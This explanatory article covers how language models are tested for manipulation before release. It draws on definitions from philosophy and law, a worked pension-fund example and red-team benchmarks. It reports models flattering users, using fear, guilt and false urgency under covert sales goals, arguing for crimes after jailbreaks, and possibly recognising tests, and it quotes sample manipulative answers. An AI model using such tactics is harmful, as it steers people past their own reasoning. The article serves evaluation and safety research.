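# Testing language models for manipulation and undue persuasion before release, and what expert reviewers can miss

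## How models are tested before release

Tests for manipulation, usually done before a language model is released, check whether it pushes people towards beliefs or choices by unfair means. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses a person's reasoning, for example by playing on guilt or inventing a deadline so that the person doesn't stop to think. Several large developers, including Google, Anthropic and xAI, now run such tests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation as one of three dangerous capabilities under assessment, alongside cyberattack and weapons of mass destruction.

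### Language models and system prompts

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers first train it on a huge amount of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers (the "weights") until the program is good at predicting what comes next. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions, and the result is a product like ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The model writes its reply to a message a fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on all the text before it.

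Whoever deploys a model can place instructions, called the system prompt, before the conversation. A shop might use one to make the model recommend the shop's own brand. The customer normally doesn't see it, though some companies publish theirs. A system prompt changes the text the model is continuing without changing its weights, and a model trained well to follow instructions will also follow the ones in the system prompt.

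A system prompt can change test results substantially. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 both without a system prompt and with a near-final version of the prompt for its own chat site (*System Card*, 2026). The model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of single harmful requests without the prompt and 99.53% with it. The gap was much wider in longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, where the model behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of conversations without the prompt (±14 percentage points) and 94% with it (±7). The prompt made no clear difference in conversations about elections, where the figures were 90% without it and 88% with it.

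A system prompt can also make a model more manipulative. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro hidden instructions to persuade people to take one side of a policy question. When the instructions also told the model to use manipulative tactics, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one of the eight tactics the researchers were looking for, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. When the instructions instead told the model not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation, the figure was 8.8%. A reported manipulation rate therefore means very little unless the reader knows what instructions the model was given.

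### From training to the system card

Companies differ in the details, but the order of events before a release is roughly the same everywhere.

The developer's engineers train the model, with help from paid crowd workers who compare answers and try to provoke bad ones. Testing starts before training ends. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes tests of several "snapshots", which are copies of the model from different points in training. Some were "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. These versions are not meant for sale, but testing them gives an idea of what the model could do if its safeguards failed. Some checks now come before a developer's own staff get general access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company introduced alignment tests that could block internal use, followed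 by a period of restricted use.

The developer then runs internal tests on the finished or nearly finished model. Many are long lists of single requests. Others are whole conversations, often with a machine playing the user. At Anthropic, in-house policy experts describe an imaginary user's persona, objectives and tactics, and an older Claude model plays the part. The company's set for influence operations has sixteen such scenarios with ten conversations each, in which the user reveals a deceptive purpose only gradually. People also simply talk to the model. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that its experts spend significant time with each new model before launch, and that the company informally calls this "vibe checks".

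Outsiders usually get access around this stage. Some run red-team tests, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model misbehave. One contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 74 hours on Claude Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests, trying to get help with hacking. An outside researcher may explore whatever looks interesting, while an outside auditor has to judge whether the model is safe to release. Outsiders do less of the testing than developers do. Anthropic, for example, ran most of the tests on Fable 5.1 itself.

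Depending on the test, a human expert, a crowd worker or another language model then scores what the model wrote, generally using a written rubric.

The developer decides whether to release a model. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer oversaw the decision on which level of safeguards Sonnet 4.5 needed. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets out steps for identifying a risk, reducing it, and deciding whether to accept what remains. Testers supply evidence for these decisions, but the people deciding can weigh it badly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. The automated tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI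 released it anyway, then withdrew it. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the numbers over the experts. That seems right, but OpenAI had also made an earlier mistake. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode points out that OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so its good results didn't measure the problem.

The system card comes last. In it, the developer reports how it tested a model and what it found. Google calls its version a "model card". The developer publishes the card at or near the model's release and may revise it later. OpenAI published the card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 and revised it on three later dates that month. One revision corrected health scores from a misconfigured test. Another added a statement that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across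 settings".

Developers and auditors choose what to include in evaluation reports, which limits what readers can learn from them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on leading models from 0 to 2 for how fully they covered several topics. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the testers evaluated, 0.35 for the testers' resources and access to the model, and 0.15 for how the testers were chosen and paid. Twelve reports gave some detail on the testers' expertise, but only three gave any on their background. The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the tests. Still, who the testers were matters a good deal when a result depends on their judgement of whether a text was manipulative.

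### Three questions, three instruments

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) made an early and influential case for tests of this kind. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. They argued that developers should test what harm a model can do and, separately, how inclined it is to do it, and should use the results to guide decisions about training, release and security. Persuasion and manipulation is one of the nine dangerous capabilities they list. It covers shaping people's beliefs, "even towards untrue beliefs", and getting people to do things they otherwise wouldn't, including unethical acts.

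For manipulation, this distinction gives two questions, and a third comes from the people at the other end.

Capability tests measure whether a model can manipulate people when told to, which matters because a propagandist or fraudster would tell it to. Anthropic tested a helpful-only version of its September 2026 model on simulated social media campaigns, one to suppress votes and one to inflame social divisions. The model's median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32. The version with full safety training refused to take part.

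A model's propensity to manipulate is how often it uses manipulative tactics under stated conditions. Testers can measure this under any instructions, including orders to manipulate, but ordinary users will be most interested in the rate without such orders. The 8.8% from Akbulut and colleagues comes close to that rate. Their model was not told to manipulate, but it was told to persuade someone. The rate could well be lower when a person asks a chatbot for neutral advice.

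Efficacy is how far people's beliefs or actions change after dealing with the model, compared with a control group. A model that uses manipulative tactics more often does not necessarily change more minds. In the policy experiments of Akbulut and colleagues, the model instructed to manipulate used these tactics more than three times as often as the model without those instructions, but the researchers found no significant difference in how many people changed their views. Counting tactics and measuring effects are therefore poor substitutes for each other.

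Testers have three methods for answering these questions. Expert readers judge the model's outputs and can notice things that nobody thought to put in a rubric, but they are slow and expensive. Automated graders are language models instructed to score another model's outputs, and they can handle any number of them. For instance, Anthropic measures political even-handedness by using a Claude model to compare answers to 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides. Both methods examine only text, so they can address capability and propensity but can't establish efficacy, which depends on how the text affected the person reading it.

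Testing whether a model can influence people requires experiments with human participants. Simulated people are not an adequate substitute, as Anthropic conceded about its own campaign test. The scores fell in the range the company associates with its higher level of concern about manipulation, but it classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the model scored near the top of the scale and the targets were copies of Claude. Nobody knows whether a campaign that sways simulated voters would also work on real people.

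A persuasion experiment needs a control group because people can change their minds for reasons other than the model. Someone who spends ten minutes on a policy question, for example, may change their view just from thinking about it. Researchers therefore assign people at random to the model or to an alternative, then compare the two groups. With enough people, this randomisation makes the groups similar at the start, even in ways nobody thought to measure. If they differ at the end by more than chance would explain, the model is the likely cause.

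Akbulut and colleagues tested a language model for manipulation with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on questions of policy, finance and health. About a third talked to the model when it had a covert goal and instructions to manipulate them, a third talked to it when it had only the covert goal, and a third, the control group, read information cards. The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison shows what a conversation with the model adds to one-sided reading. This is a stricter test than a comparison with no information. Google DeepMind (2026) says that these studies are the foundation for how it tests its models for manipulation.

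### Why testers want an answer before release

Releasing a model would give testers far more to observe, but it would also expose far more people to any fault. Shevlane and colleagues describe deployment as a large increase in a model's exposure to the world, and therefore in possible risk. When OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update, ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If a model manipulated someone in one conversation out of ten thousand, and each of those users had one conversation a week, there would be 50,000 cases a week. A test of a few hundred conversations would probably not find any.

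Waiting for complaints is also a weaker safeguard against manipulation than against other faults. A user who gets a wrong answer about train times finds out at the station, but one whom a model has talked into something by unfair means may never realise it, and so can't report it.

Before release, a model has no ordinary users except the company's staff and perhaps a small trial group. Testers can still reliably observe the model's behaviour, and Akbulut and colleagues give this as a reason to measure attempts at manipulation as well as their results. They add that an attempt can wrong a person even when it fails. But a model may behave differently in use than in a test. Users will make requests that no tester thought of, and OpenAI lists "evaluation awareness", a model's recognition that it is being tested, among the limits on its own findings. Shevlane and colleagues therefore want testing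 to continue after release, but the decision to release has to be based on the evidence available beforehand.

Much of this testing depends on people reading outputs and judging them. Automated graders reduce the reading but still rely on human judgement, because developers check the graders against human ratings. Akbulut and colleagues checked theirs against 5,401 annotations from crowd workers, along with others from experts and their own team. But reviewers can themselves be persuaded. If a model argues a one-sided case so well that an expert thinks it is fair, the expert will mark it harmless, and it will get the same score as an answer that really was harmless.

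## Where persuasion becomes manipulation or undue influence

Researchers, philosophers and courts define manipulation differently, so whether a one-sided answer counts as manipulation depends on the definition. Applying all of the definitions to the same few sentences shows where the definitions differ.

### Five answers to a saver

A saver with £50,000 in a pension asks a language model to compare two funds. Both have grown by an average of 5% a year over the past ten years, after charges. Fund A charges 0.3% a year and lost 24% in its worst year. Fund B charges 0.5% and lost 16% in its worst year. So A is cheaper and B is steadier, and a good adviser who knew this saver would call it a tie. The model might give any of these answers:

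- The false figure: "Fund A charges 0.3% a year and fund B charges 1.5%. I'd go with A."
- The fear appeal: "People who pick the wrong fund end up choosing between heating and food. Don't let that be you. Stay away from fund B."
- The selective answer: "Fund A charges 0.3% a year and fund B charges 0.5%, so A would save you about £100 in the first year. Both have grown by 5% a year."
- The slanted answer: "Fund A is the cheaper fund, at 0.3% a year, and it kept 76% of its value even in its worst year. Fund B costs two-thirds more, at 0.5%, and lost 16% in its worst year. Both have grown by 5% a year."
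- The balanced answer: "Fund A charges 0.3% a year and fund B charges 0.5%. In their worst years A lost 24% and B lost 16%. Both have grown by 5% a year. Choose A if cost matters more to you, and B if a big fall would worry you. Otherwise there's little between them."

The selective answer contains only true statements but leaves out the worst years. The slanted answer contains the same facts as the balanced one, but it describes fund A's worst year by the share of its value the fund kept and fund B's by the share it lost.

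### Persuasion and its neighbours

Persuasion is any attempt to change a person's beliefs or behavior by communicating with them. It includes honest argument, so calling an answer persuasive isn't a criticism.

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, divided persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion is likely to change or reinforce someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation is likely to do so by misrepresenting information or exploiting cognitive biases (predictable errors that come from mental shortcuts), and must also be likely to degrade the person's decision-making.

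Deception is the kind of manipulation that creates a false belief, for example by citing a false figure. Manipulation can also work by making a person feel frightened or guilty, even if they believe nothing untrue.

Coercion leaves a person with only one acceptable option. None of the five answers is coercive, since the saver can still choose fund B after reading any of them. Nudging also leaves every option open, but changes the setting in which people choose, for instance by putting healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria. Philosophers disagree about whether nudges are manipulative. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue that some are. In their view, a nutrition label helps people think, while the eye-level food plausibly works because diners don't notice the arrangement.

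Rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, as El-Sayed and colleagues admit. A fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and shame a client's body in the same session. The selective answer also fits both definitions. It gives relevant facts, which is rational persuasion, but it omits the one fact in fund B's favour, which the same researchers list as "cherry-picking". Every summary omits something, so an omission matters if it is likely to damage the decision. This one is likely to, because steadiness is fund B's only advantage.

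The researchers also sorted persuasion methods into six groups and ranked them by their risk of harm to a person's reasoning. Deception and open manipulation, such as fearmongering and gaslighting, rank highest. In the middle are humanlike behaviour, building trust and rapport (including through flattery), and changes to how choices are presented, such as cherry-picking and framing. Personalisation ranks lowest because fitting a sound argument to someone's interests does not harm their reasoning. The ranking is a guide to which problems developers should tackle first, though the researchers say it is not an exact science. It places false figures and fear appeals above selective and slanted answers, even though readers are less likely to notice the latter.

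### Hidden influence and faulty states of mind

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person decides. An influence is hidden if the person doesn't notice it and couldn't easily notice it by trying to work out what was affecting them. Framing can be hidden in this sense even when every statement is true, so the slanted answer is manipulative if someone intended the slant. The fear appeal probably isn't manipulative, because the saver can see that the model is trying to scare them. Susser and colleagues reason that people can allow for an influence once they know about it.

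The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) raises a good objection to the view that manipulation must be hidden. People notice guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure and still call them manipulative, and someone can recognise a guilt trip and give in to it anyway.

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, defined manipulation as an attempt to make someone fall short of three standards: beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. All four answers that favour fund A can count as manipulation under this definition. The false figure produces a false belief, and the fear appeal produces more fear than a tie between two decent funds warrants. The selective answer keeps the saver's attention on charges, and the slanted answer does the same more weakly.

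Philosophers who take this approach disagree about whose standards determine whether a belief or emotion is faulty. Some, including Noggle in 1996, use the influencer's own standards, while others ask whether the belief or emotion really is faulty. The second version is easier to apply to a language model because nobody has to establish what the model regards as a bad reason.

Neither version easily accounts for pressure. Suppose the model asks the saver every day why they haven't moved to fund A yet. The saver may give in without any false belief, still thinking the move is a bad idea. Noggle's newer "Mistake Account" (2025) covers this by treating action against one's better judgement as another kind of induced mistake. Whether all pressure works that way is an open question. Shlomo Cohen, another philosopher discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that manipulation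 has no sharp boundary and that influences only resemble the clear cases more or less closely. If Cohen is right, reviewers using a yes-or-no rubric have to apply a sharp boundary that doesn't exist.

A statement or selection of statements is biased when it favors one side more than the evidence does. Bias and manipulation often occur together, but neither implies the other. A leaflet headed "The case for fund A" is biased, but it is open about its purpose. Flattery can steer a saver without making any claim about the funds.

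The table applies the four definitions to the five answers.

| Answer | Exploits a bias or misrepresents, and harms the decision | Hidden and intended | Produces a faulty state of mind | Biased claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False figure | Yes | Yes, if someone intended it | Yes | Yes |
| Fear appeal | Yes | No, if the saver can see the attempt | Yes | Yes |
| Selective | Yes, though it also fits rational persuasion | Yes, if someone intended it | Yes | Yes |
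| Slanted | Probably | Yes, if someone intended it | Arguable | Borderline |
| Balanced | No | No | No | No |

### What courts look for

Undue influence sways a person more than the reasons offered justify, or in a way the person would object to if they were aware of it. Courts use the term more narrowly, and they consider much more than the words the parties exchanged.

A leading English contract case on undue influence is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), which mostly concerned wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' business debts. Lord Nicholls, one of the judges, wrote that courts investigate "how the intention was produced". They set a transaction aside if the consent can't fairly count as an expression of free will. One form of undue influence is open pressure, such as an unlawful threat. The other, which needs no overt act of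 persuasion, arises when someone has gained influence over a person, often through trust, and takes unfair advantage of it.

Lord Nicholls gave the example of a nineteenth-century father, short of money, who got his inexperienced children to pledge their future inheritance against his mortgage debts. The judge in that case had no direct evidence of pressure but inferred it from the circumstances, and the father never came to court. Today, a claimant normally has to show that they trusted the other party with their finances and that the transaction needs an explanation. The other party then has to provide one. Showing that the claimant understood the deal isn't enough, because a person can understand a large gift and still be acting under someone's influence.

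Someone who challenges a will for undue influence has to prove it, and often can't. According to the Law Commission's report, quoted in Today's Family Lawyer's *Marriage, cohabitation and undue influence amongst key recommendations*, a court with only circumstantial evidence is likely to find that the testator (the person making the will) "was persuaded legitimately, rather than coerced". The Commission wants courts to be able to infer undue influence from reasonable grounds for suspicion. Its draft law, quoted in Hull & Hull's *Law Commission Recommends Reversing the Onus of Proof for Undue Influence* (2025), defines undue influence as "overpowering the testator's volition (without convincing the testator's judgment)". The proposal had not become law by July 2025.

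Legal systems also differ on whether the victim must lose out. In *Etridge*, Lord Nicholls confirmed that undue influence does not require disadvantage, although cases rarely arise without it. The statute in FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code* defines undue influence as "excessive persuasion" that overcomes a person's free will and "results in inequity". California courts must consider the victim's vulnerability, the influencer's apparent authority, the tactics used and the fairness of the result, but an unfair result alone doesn't prove undue influence. The saver would struggle to prove it under this statute because the two funds are equally good. An English court would not require a loss, but an ordinary choice between two equal funds hardly calls for an explanation.

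A court could not classify the five answers from their text alone. The false figure is a misrepresentation, but Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Undue Influence* (2016), describing American contract law, attributes the unfairness of undue influence to the misuse of trust or power. Even the balanced answer could be part of a case of undue influence if it came from a relative who had run the saver's finances for years and then pushed the saver towards the fund that paid a commission. A chatbot that someone consults about money every day might gain similar influence over them, and a tester who read only one conversation wouldn't see it.

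### Process harm and outcome harm

A person suffers process harm when an influence bypasses or undermines their reasoning, and outcome harm when they end up worse off. For example, a saver might ask a model to compare two equally good funds, A and B. If the saver chooses A because the answer was slanted, they suffer process harm but no outcome harm, since B was no better. If they read a balanced answer, think it over and choose B, and B then has a terrible decade, they may lose money, which is outcome harm without process harm.

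Manipulation can leave its target better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, until a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The friend may have done the right thing, but helping her honestly would have been better. Conversely, El-Sayed and colleagues point out that good reasons can cause harm when the person lacks a vital fact. For example, someone may accept a sound argument for giving a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

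Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always involves process harm, which is largely true by definition because they define manipulation as circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. But a particular tactic may fail to do this. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that manipulation can leave a person fully autonomous, and that researchers who allege a loss of autonomy need to demonstrate it empirically. A saver who laughs at the fear appeal and asks for the worst-year figures has kept their reasoning intact. The attempt may still have been wrong, but counting it as harm to the saver's reasoning assumes an effect without measuring it.

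Outcome measures have a similar gap. Akbulut and colleagues use changes in belief and behaviour as a stand-in for outcome harm, and they call the result "persuasive efficacy" because honest arguments may have caused some of the change. The change may also be harmless, as when an undecided saver settles on fund A and adds to the measured effect without being worse off.

El-Sayed and colleagues concentrated on process for practical reasons. Outcomes depend heavily on the individual. For example, advice to count calories may help one person and endanger another who is already underweight. People also agree more widely that manipulation is wrong than they do about which outcomes are bad. But a model can pass every test of process and still use good arguments to steer people into bad decisions.

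### Three disputed cases

Strong advice can be correct. Suppose fund B charged 2.5% a year, and the saver was 25 years from retirement and about to choose it. If both funds grew by 5.3% a year before charges, the £50,000 would become about £169,000 in fund A and £100,000 in fund B. The model replies, "Fund B could cost you nearly £70,000. Please don't choose it." This is alarming, but on Noggle's standard an emotion that fits the facts is not a fault. Graphic warnings about smoking can be defended in a similar way.

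The objection is that a correct conclusion doesn't excuse every way of reaching it. The philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that we can manipulate people into doing what they have good reason to do, by getting them to do it for the wrong reason. If the model had told a story about pensioners freezing instead of discussing charges, the saver would have picked the right fund without learning why it was right, and might be persuaded to pick an expensive one next time. The advice about £70,000 seems fair and the story doesn't. Both appeal to fear and lead to the same fund, so a reviewer who checks only the conclusion, or who flags every appeal to fear, would miss the difference.

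It is harder to say whether unintended influence counts as manipulation. A model might favour fund A because its training text happened to include a lot of fund A's advertising. On Susser and colleagues' definition this isn't manipulation, since no one meant to steer the saver. The best argument for requiring intent is that some influence is unavoidable. An answer has to mention one fund first, and if every accident of order were manipulation, the word would mean very little. Intent also seems to matter morally. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, passengers on a crowded train can't help bumping into one another, but this is quite different from a man using the crush to shove a job rival out of the door.

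But the effect on the saver is the same whether or not anyone planned it. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that someone can manipulate through recklessness, by wanting a result and not caring how they get it. Michael Klenk, also a philosopher, says it is enough to disregard whether one's method shows people real reasons. Software fits these descriptions well. A program that tries many messages and keeps whichever sells most may end up using guilt and false urgency, though no designer chose either. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) avoids the problem by using "intention" in a purely functional sense, to mean a pattern of behaviour that pushes people in some direction, without assuming that the model is conscious or has aims of its own. This approach is better for testing, because a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know if it steers savers to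 fund A, even by accident.

Some users welcome flattery. Suppose the model tells the saver, "You've clearly done your homework. Someone as careful as you will see the appeal of fund A," and the saver enjoys it. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulation is a pervasive and often harmless part of human relationships, including romance, and that a self-governing person wouldn't necessarily want to be rid of it. A saver who recognises the compliment as flattery and likes it anyway hasn't obviously lost anything, and forbidding such flattery might also be condescending.

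But a saver can welcome praise without agreeing to be steered by it. The compliment presents fund A as the choice of careful people without giving any reason to choose it, and it may work precisely because the saver enjoys it. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had pleased the users who tried it, so approval at the time is weak evidence that flattery is harmless. Srivastav and colleagues describe a chatbot that praises a user's insightful questions and tells them to trust their instincts, which could be kind or a way to stop them doubting. A fairer test would be to tell the saver afterwards that the compliment made people more likely to choose fund A, ask whether they mind, and count the influence as undue if they do.

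### What testers can score from text

If manipulation is defined by visible tactics, testers can score text by having reviewers mark fear appeals, flattery or false urgency and then compare their marks. But some tactics aren't visible without further information. A charge of 1.5% looks as plausible as a charge of 0.5%, and a reviewer can't tell from the selective answer that the worst years are missing. Catching either fault requires the funds' fact sheets. A reviewer can judge the slanted answer from its text alone, but only by stopping to convert "kept 76%" into "lost 24%".

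A definition based on intent requires evidence from outside the conversation, such as the system prompt, the training data or the developer's records. The five answers would read the same whether a fund manager had paid for them or they had arisen by chance. Testers can supply the intent by giving the model a covert goal in hidden instructions, but they then learn less about how it behaves without one.

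Measuring the effects of an answer requires testing it on people. If half of savers chose fund A after the balanced answer and 60% chose it after the slanted one, the wording would have changed the choice of one saver in ten, but no single transcript would show which one. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition falls between tactics and effects, because it covers outputs "likely" to change minds and "likely" to damage decisions. A reviewer who applies it to a transcript is predicting how other people will react.

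## How red-team tests try to draw manipulation out

To test a model for manipulation, testers have to decide which behaviour to look for, put the model in a situation where it might behave that way, and count how often it does. Each step can greatly change the result.

### Building a test

Suppose a developer fears that its model will frighten customers into buying financial products, as in the fear appeal about heating and food.

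Testers first have to define the behaviour narrowly enough to count it. "Manipulates savers" is too vague, because two readers could disagree about almost any one-sided answer. "Appeals to fear" is narrower, and adding a written definition with examples helps further. For their study of Gemini 3 Pro, Akbulut and colleagues chose eight tactics from a longer list by El-Sayed and colleagues, after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. The eight are appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups of people, making someone doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity.

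Next, the testers write a scenario that sets out who the user is, what they want and what information the model has about them. The scenario has to give the model a chance to manipulate the user. If the saver only asks what a pension is, the model has no opportunity to frighten them, so even a hundred harmless answers would be weak evidence that it doesn't manipulate users. But if the scenario is too contrived, a bad result isn't evidence of how the model behaves in real use.

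In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested models from six companies for other kinds of misbehaviour, but their method would work for manipulation too. They imagined a setting in which a failure would do harm, wrote it up as a simulation, and ran it with Petri, an open-source tool in which an auditing program holds a long conversation with the model. Then they read the transcripts themselves. They warn readers to be careful with the resulting rates, because they were deliberately searching for failures and often fitted scenario details to the models they were working on. A model with a low rate may just have a weak spot they didn't find.

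The testers then run the scenario many times because a model's replies vary between runs. Lynch and colleagues used 20 runs per model, which they consider enough to show that a behaviour recurs but too few to rank models. By their method for calculating error bars, a model that misbehaves in 10 of 20 runs could have a true rate between about 30% and 70%, and one that never misbehaves in 20 runs could have a true rate of up to 16%.

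The last step is counting, and the result depends on the unit. A tester can report the share of replies that contain a manipulative tactic or the share of conversations that do. The share of conversations will normally be higher because a conversation has several replies in which a tactic can appear.

### How much pressure to apply

The most important choice in the scenario is what the model's hidden instructions tell it to do. Testers can give it no goal at all, a covert goal, or an outright instruction to manipulate. For the saver comparing two pension funds, the three versions might look like this:

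| Pressure | Hidden instructions | What a high rate would mean |
|---|---|---|
| No goal | None, or the ones the finished product will have | Ordinary users are meeting manipulation that nobody asked for |
| Covert goal | "Get the customer to choose fund A. Don't mention this aim." | A firm that sets a sales target may get manipulation along with the sales |
| Explicit instruction | "Get the customer to choose fund A. Use fear and false deadlines." | A fraudster could use the model as a tool |

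A test that gives the model no goal measures what most people want to know, but it takes many conversations. If a model manipulates one user in a thousand, testers who run a thousand conversations have a 37% chance of seeing no cases. They would need about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Giving the model a covert goal raises the rate of manipulation, so testers need fewer conversations to observe it. They can also see which methods the model uses when it has a target and is free to choose how to reach it. This is similar to a common commercial use, in which a shop tells its chatbot to recommend the shop's own brand but may not want to deceive or frighten anyone.

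Tests that explicitly instruct the model to manipulate measure whether it will do so on request and how well. A high rate of successful manipulation is easy to interpret, but a low rate could mean either that the model refused or that it tried and did badly. Testing a helpful-only version of the model, which rarely refuses, helps distinguish the two.

Comparing the levels can be more informative than any single rate. If fear appeals appear in 1% of replies without a goal and 9% with one, the goal probably accounts for the difference, provided the testers changed nothing else.

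### Ordinary questions and requests to persuade

Researchers have turned some of these tests into benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a scoring method that anyone can rerun on a new model. Of two benchmarks from 2025, one puts very little pressure on the model to manipulate and the other puts a great deal.

*DarkBench*, by Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, has no covert goal. It consists of 660 single prompts of the kind a user might type, and automated graders check each answer for "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that steer people against their own interests. The prompts fall into six categories:

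- brand bias, such as favouring the developer's own products
- user retention, such as posing as a friend so that the user keeps coming back
- sycophancy
- anthropomorphism, such as claiming to have human feelings or experiences
- harmful generation, meaning content that could hurt someone
- sneaking, where the model changes the meaning of a text that the user only asked it to rephrase or summarise

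Across 14 models, the graders found dark patterns in 48% of answers on average. The rate varied by type of pattern, from 13% for sycophancy to 79% for sneaking.

The researchers wrote the prompts to bring these behaviours out, so the 48% rate applies only to that set of prompts and doesn't estimate how often people meet manipulation in daily use. The categories also include harms that aren't manipulation, such as writing dangerous instructions for someone who asked for them. Sneaking fits the definition much better, and it is worrying because the user has no reason to look for it. Someone who asks for a shorter version of an article about fund charges, for example, doesn't expect the summary to take a side.

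*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model will try to persuade when told to. In its Attempt to Persuade Eval, the model talks to a second model that plays the person to be persuaded, on subjects including conspiracy theories, controversial political questions and acts that almost everyone would call harmful. An automated grader decides whether each message is an attempt to persuade. The score doesn't depend on whether the simulated person changes its mind, so the researchers don't have to assume that it reacts like a real person.

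Many of the models would often argue for harmful things, especially after a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training. According to *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a later rerun of the test on newer models, many leading models had readily complied without a jailbreak when asked to persuade people to commit a crime. In the rerun, the GPT and Claude models had improved and Gemini had got worse, so a good result for one version of a model is a poor guide to the next.

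Kowal and colleagues also measure something different from manipulation. Their test, the Attempt to Persuade Eval, counts any attempt to persuade on a harmful subject, even a calm argument with no tricks in it, so a model could do badly without using a single manipulative tactic. A model that refused every harmful subject could still frighten savers away from fund B, because pensions aren't a harmful subject. The test is mostly about bad outcomes that a user has asked the model to help bring about, rather than the process of persuasion.

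### Google DeepMind's count of tactics

Akbulut and colleagues counted tactics in conversations with real people. In the public policy part of their study, they assigned each participant one of three national policies, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with direct payments to farmers. Those who talked to Gemini 3 Pro exchanged at least five rounds of messages with it, and an automated grader then looked for the eight tactics in every reply.

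The grader found at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of replies written under an instruction to manipulate and in 8.8% of those written with only a covert goal. The most common tactics were appeals to fear, maligning other groups and appeals to guilt.

The 8.8% and 30.3% figures are shares of replies, and each participant read at least five replies. If the tactics were spread randomly across replies, someone who read five would have had a 37% chance of seeing at least one tactic from the model with only a covert goal, and an 84% chance from the model instructed to manipulate. The real chances are probably lower, since tactics are likely to cluster in certain conversations, but they could still be well above the per-reply shares.

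The gap between the two rates is also hard to interpret because the instructions with only a covert goal ruled out deception. The two versions therefore differ in both the order to manipulate and the order to be truthful, and nobody can tell how much each contributed to the gap. A firm that set its chatbot a sales target might not think to tell it to be truthful. Without that order, the rate for a covert goal alone could be higher than 8.8%, particularly for tactics that depend on saying something untrue, such as false promises.

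The list of tactics matters even more, because it covers behaviour that a reader can usually see on the page. It leaves out cherry-picking, slanted framing, flattery and false statements of fact, all of which El-Sayed and colleagues count as possible means of manipulation. Of the four answers that steered the saver towards fund A, only the fear appeal contains one of the eight tactics, so the grader would pass the answer with the false figure, the selective answer and the slanted one. The 8.8% is best read as a rate of conspicuous tactics. The rate of manipulation in the researchers' own sense, which includes misrepresenting information, could be much higher.

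The count also covers only public policy, because the researchers had validated the grader only there. Nobody knows how often the model used these tactics in the finance experiments, where it had its strongest effects on people.

Finally, the researchers generated some conversations in which a program played the participant. The model used manipulative tactics more often with these simulated people than with real ones, at both levels of pressure. The researchers think this is probably because simulated and real participants converse differently. Perhaps simulated participants argue back at length, while paid volunteers give very short replies. Many tests use only simulated users, which in this case overstated the problem. With another model or subject they might understate it, and testers can't know which without running some conversations with people.

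### Experts first, automated tests second

All of these tests look for behaviour that somebody thought of beforehand. Developers can widen the search by letting experts explore the model first and then building automated tests from what they find. Anthropic's *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (2024) describes one such procedure, called Policy Vulnerability Testing.

Anthropic and outside specialists first choose a subject, such as how to vote or whether the model treats parties equally. One of the partners was Isabelle Frances-Wright of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation and extremism. The specialists write questions and put each one to the model several times. They start with what a well-meaning voter might ask, such as which forms of identification Ohio accepts at the polls, then attempt misuse, such as asking for disinformation. They judge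 the answers for accuracy and bias, and write down the correct answer or, for matters of judgement, the one they would prefer. They then meet Anthropic's staff to decide what to fix. The first round on voting procedures showed that an earlier Claude model sometimes gave wrong or outdated information about registration, and led to about ten changes.

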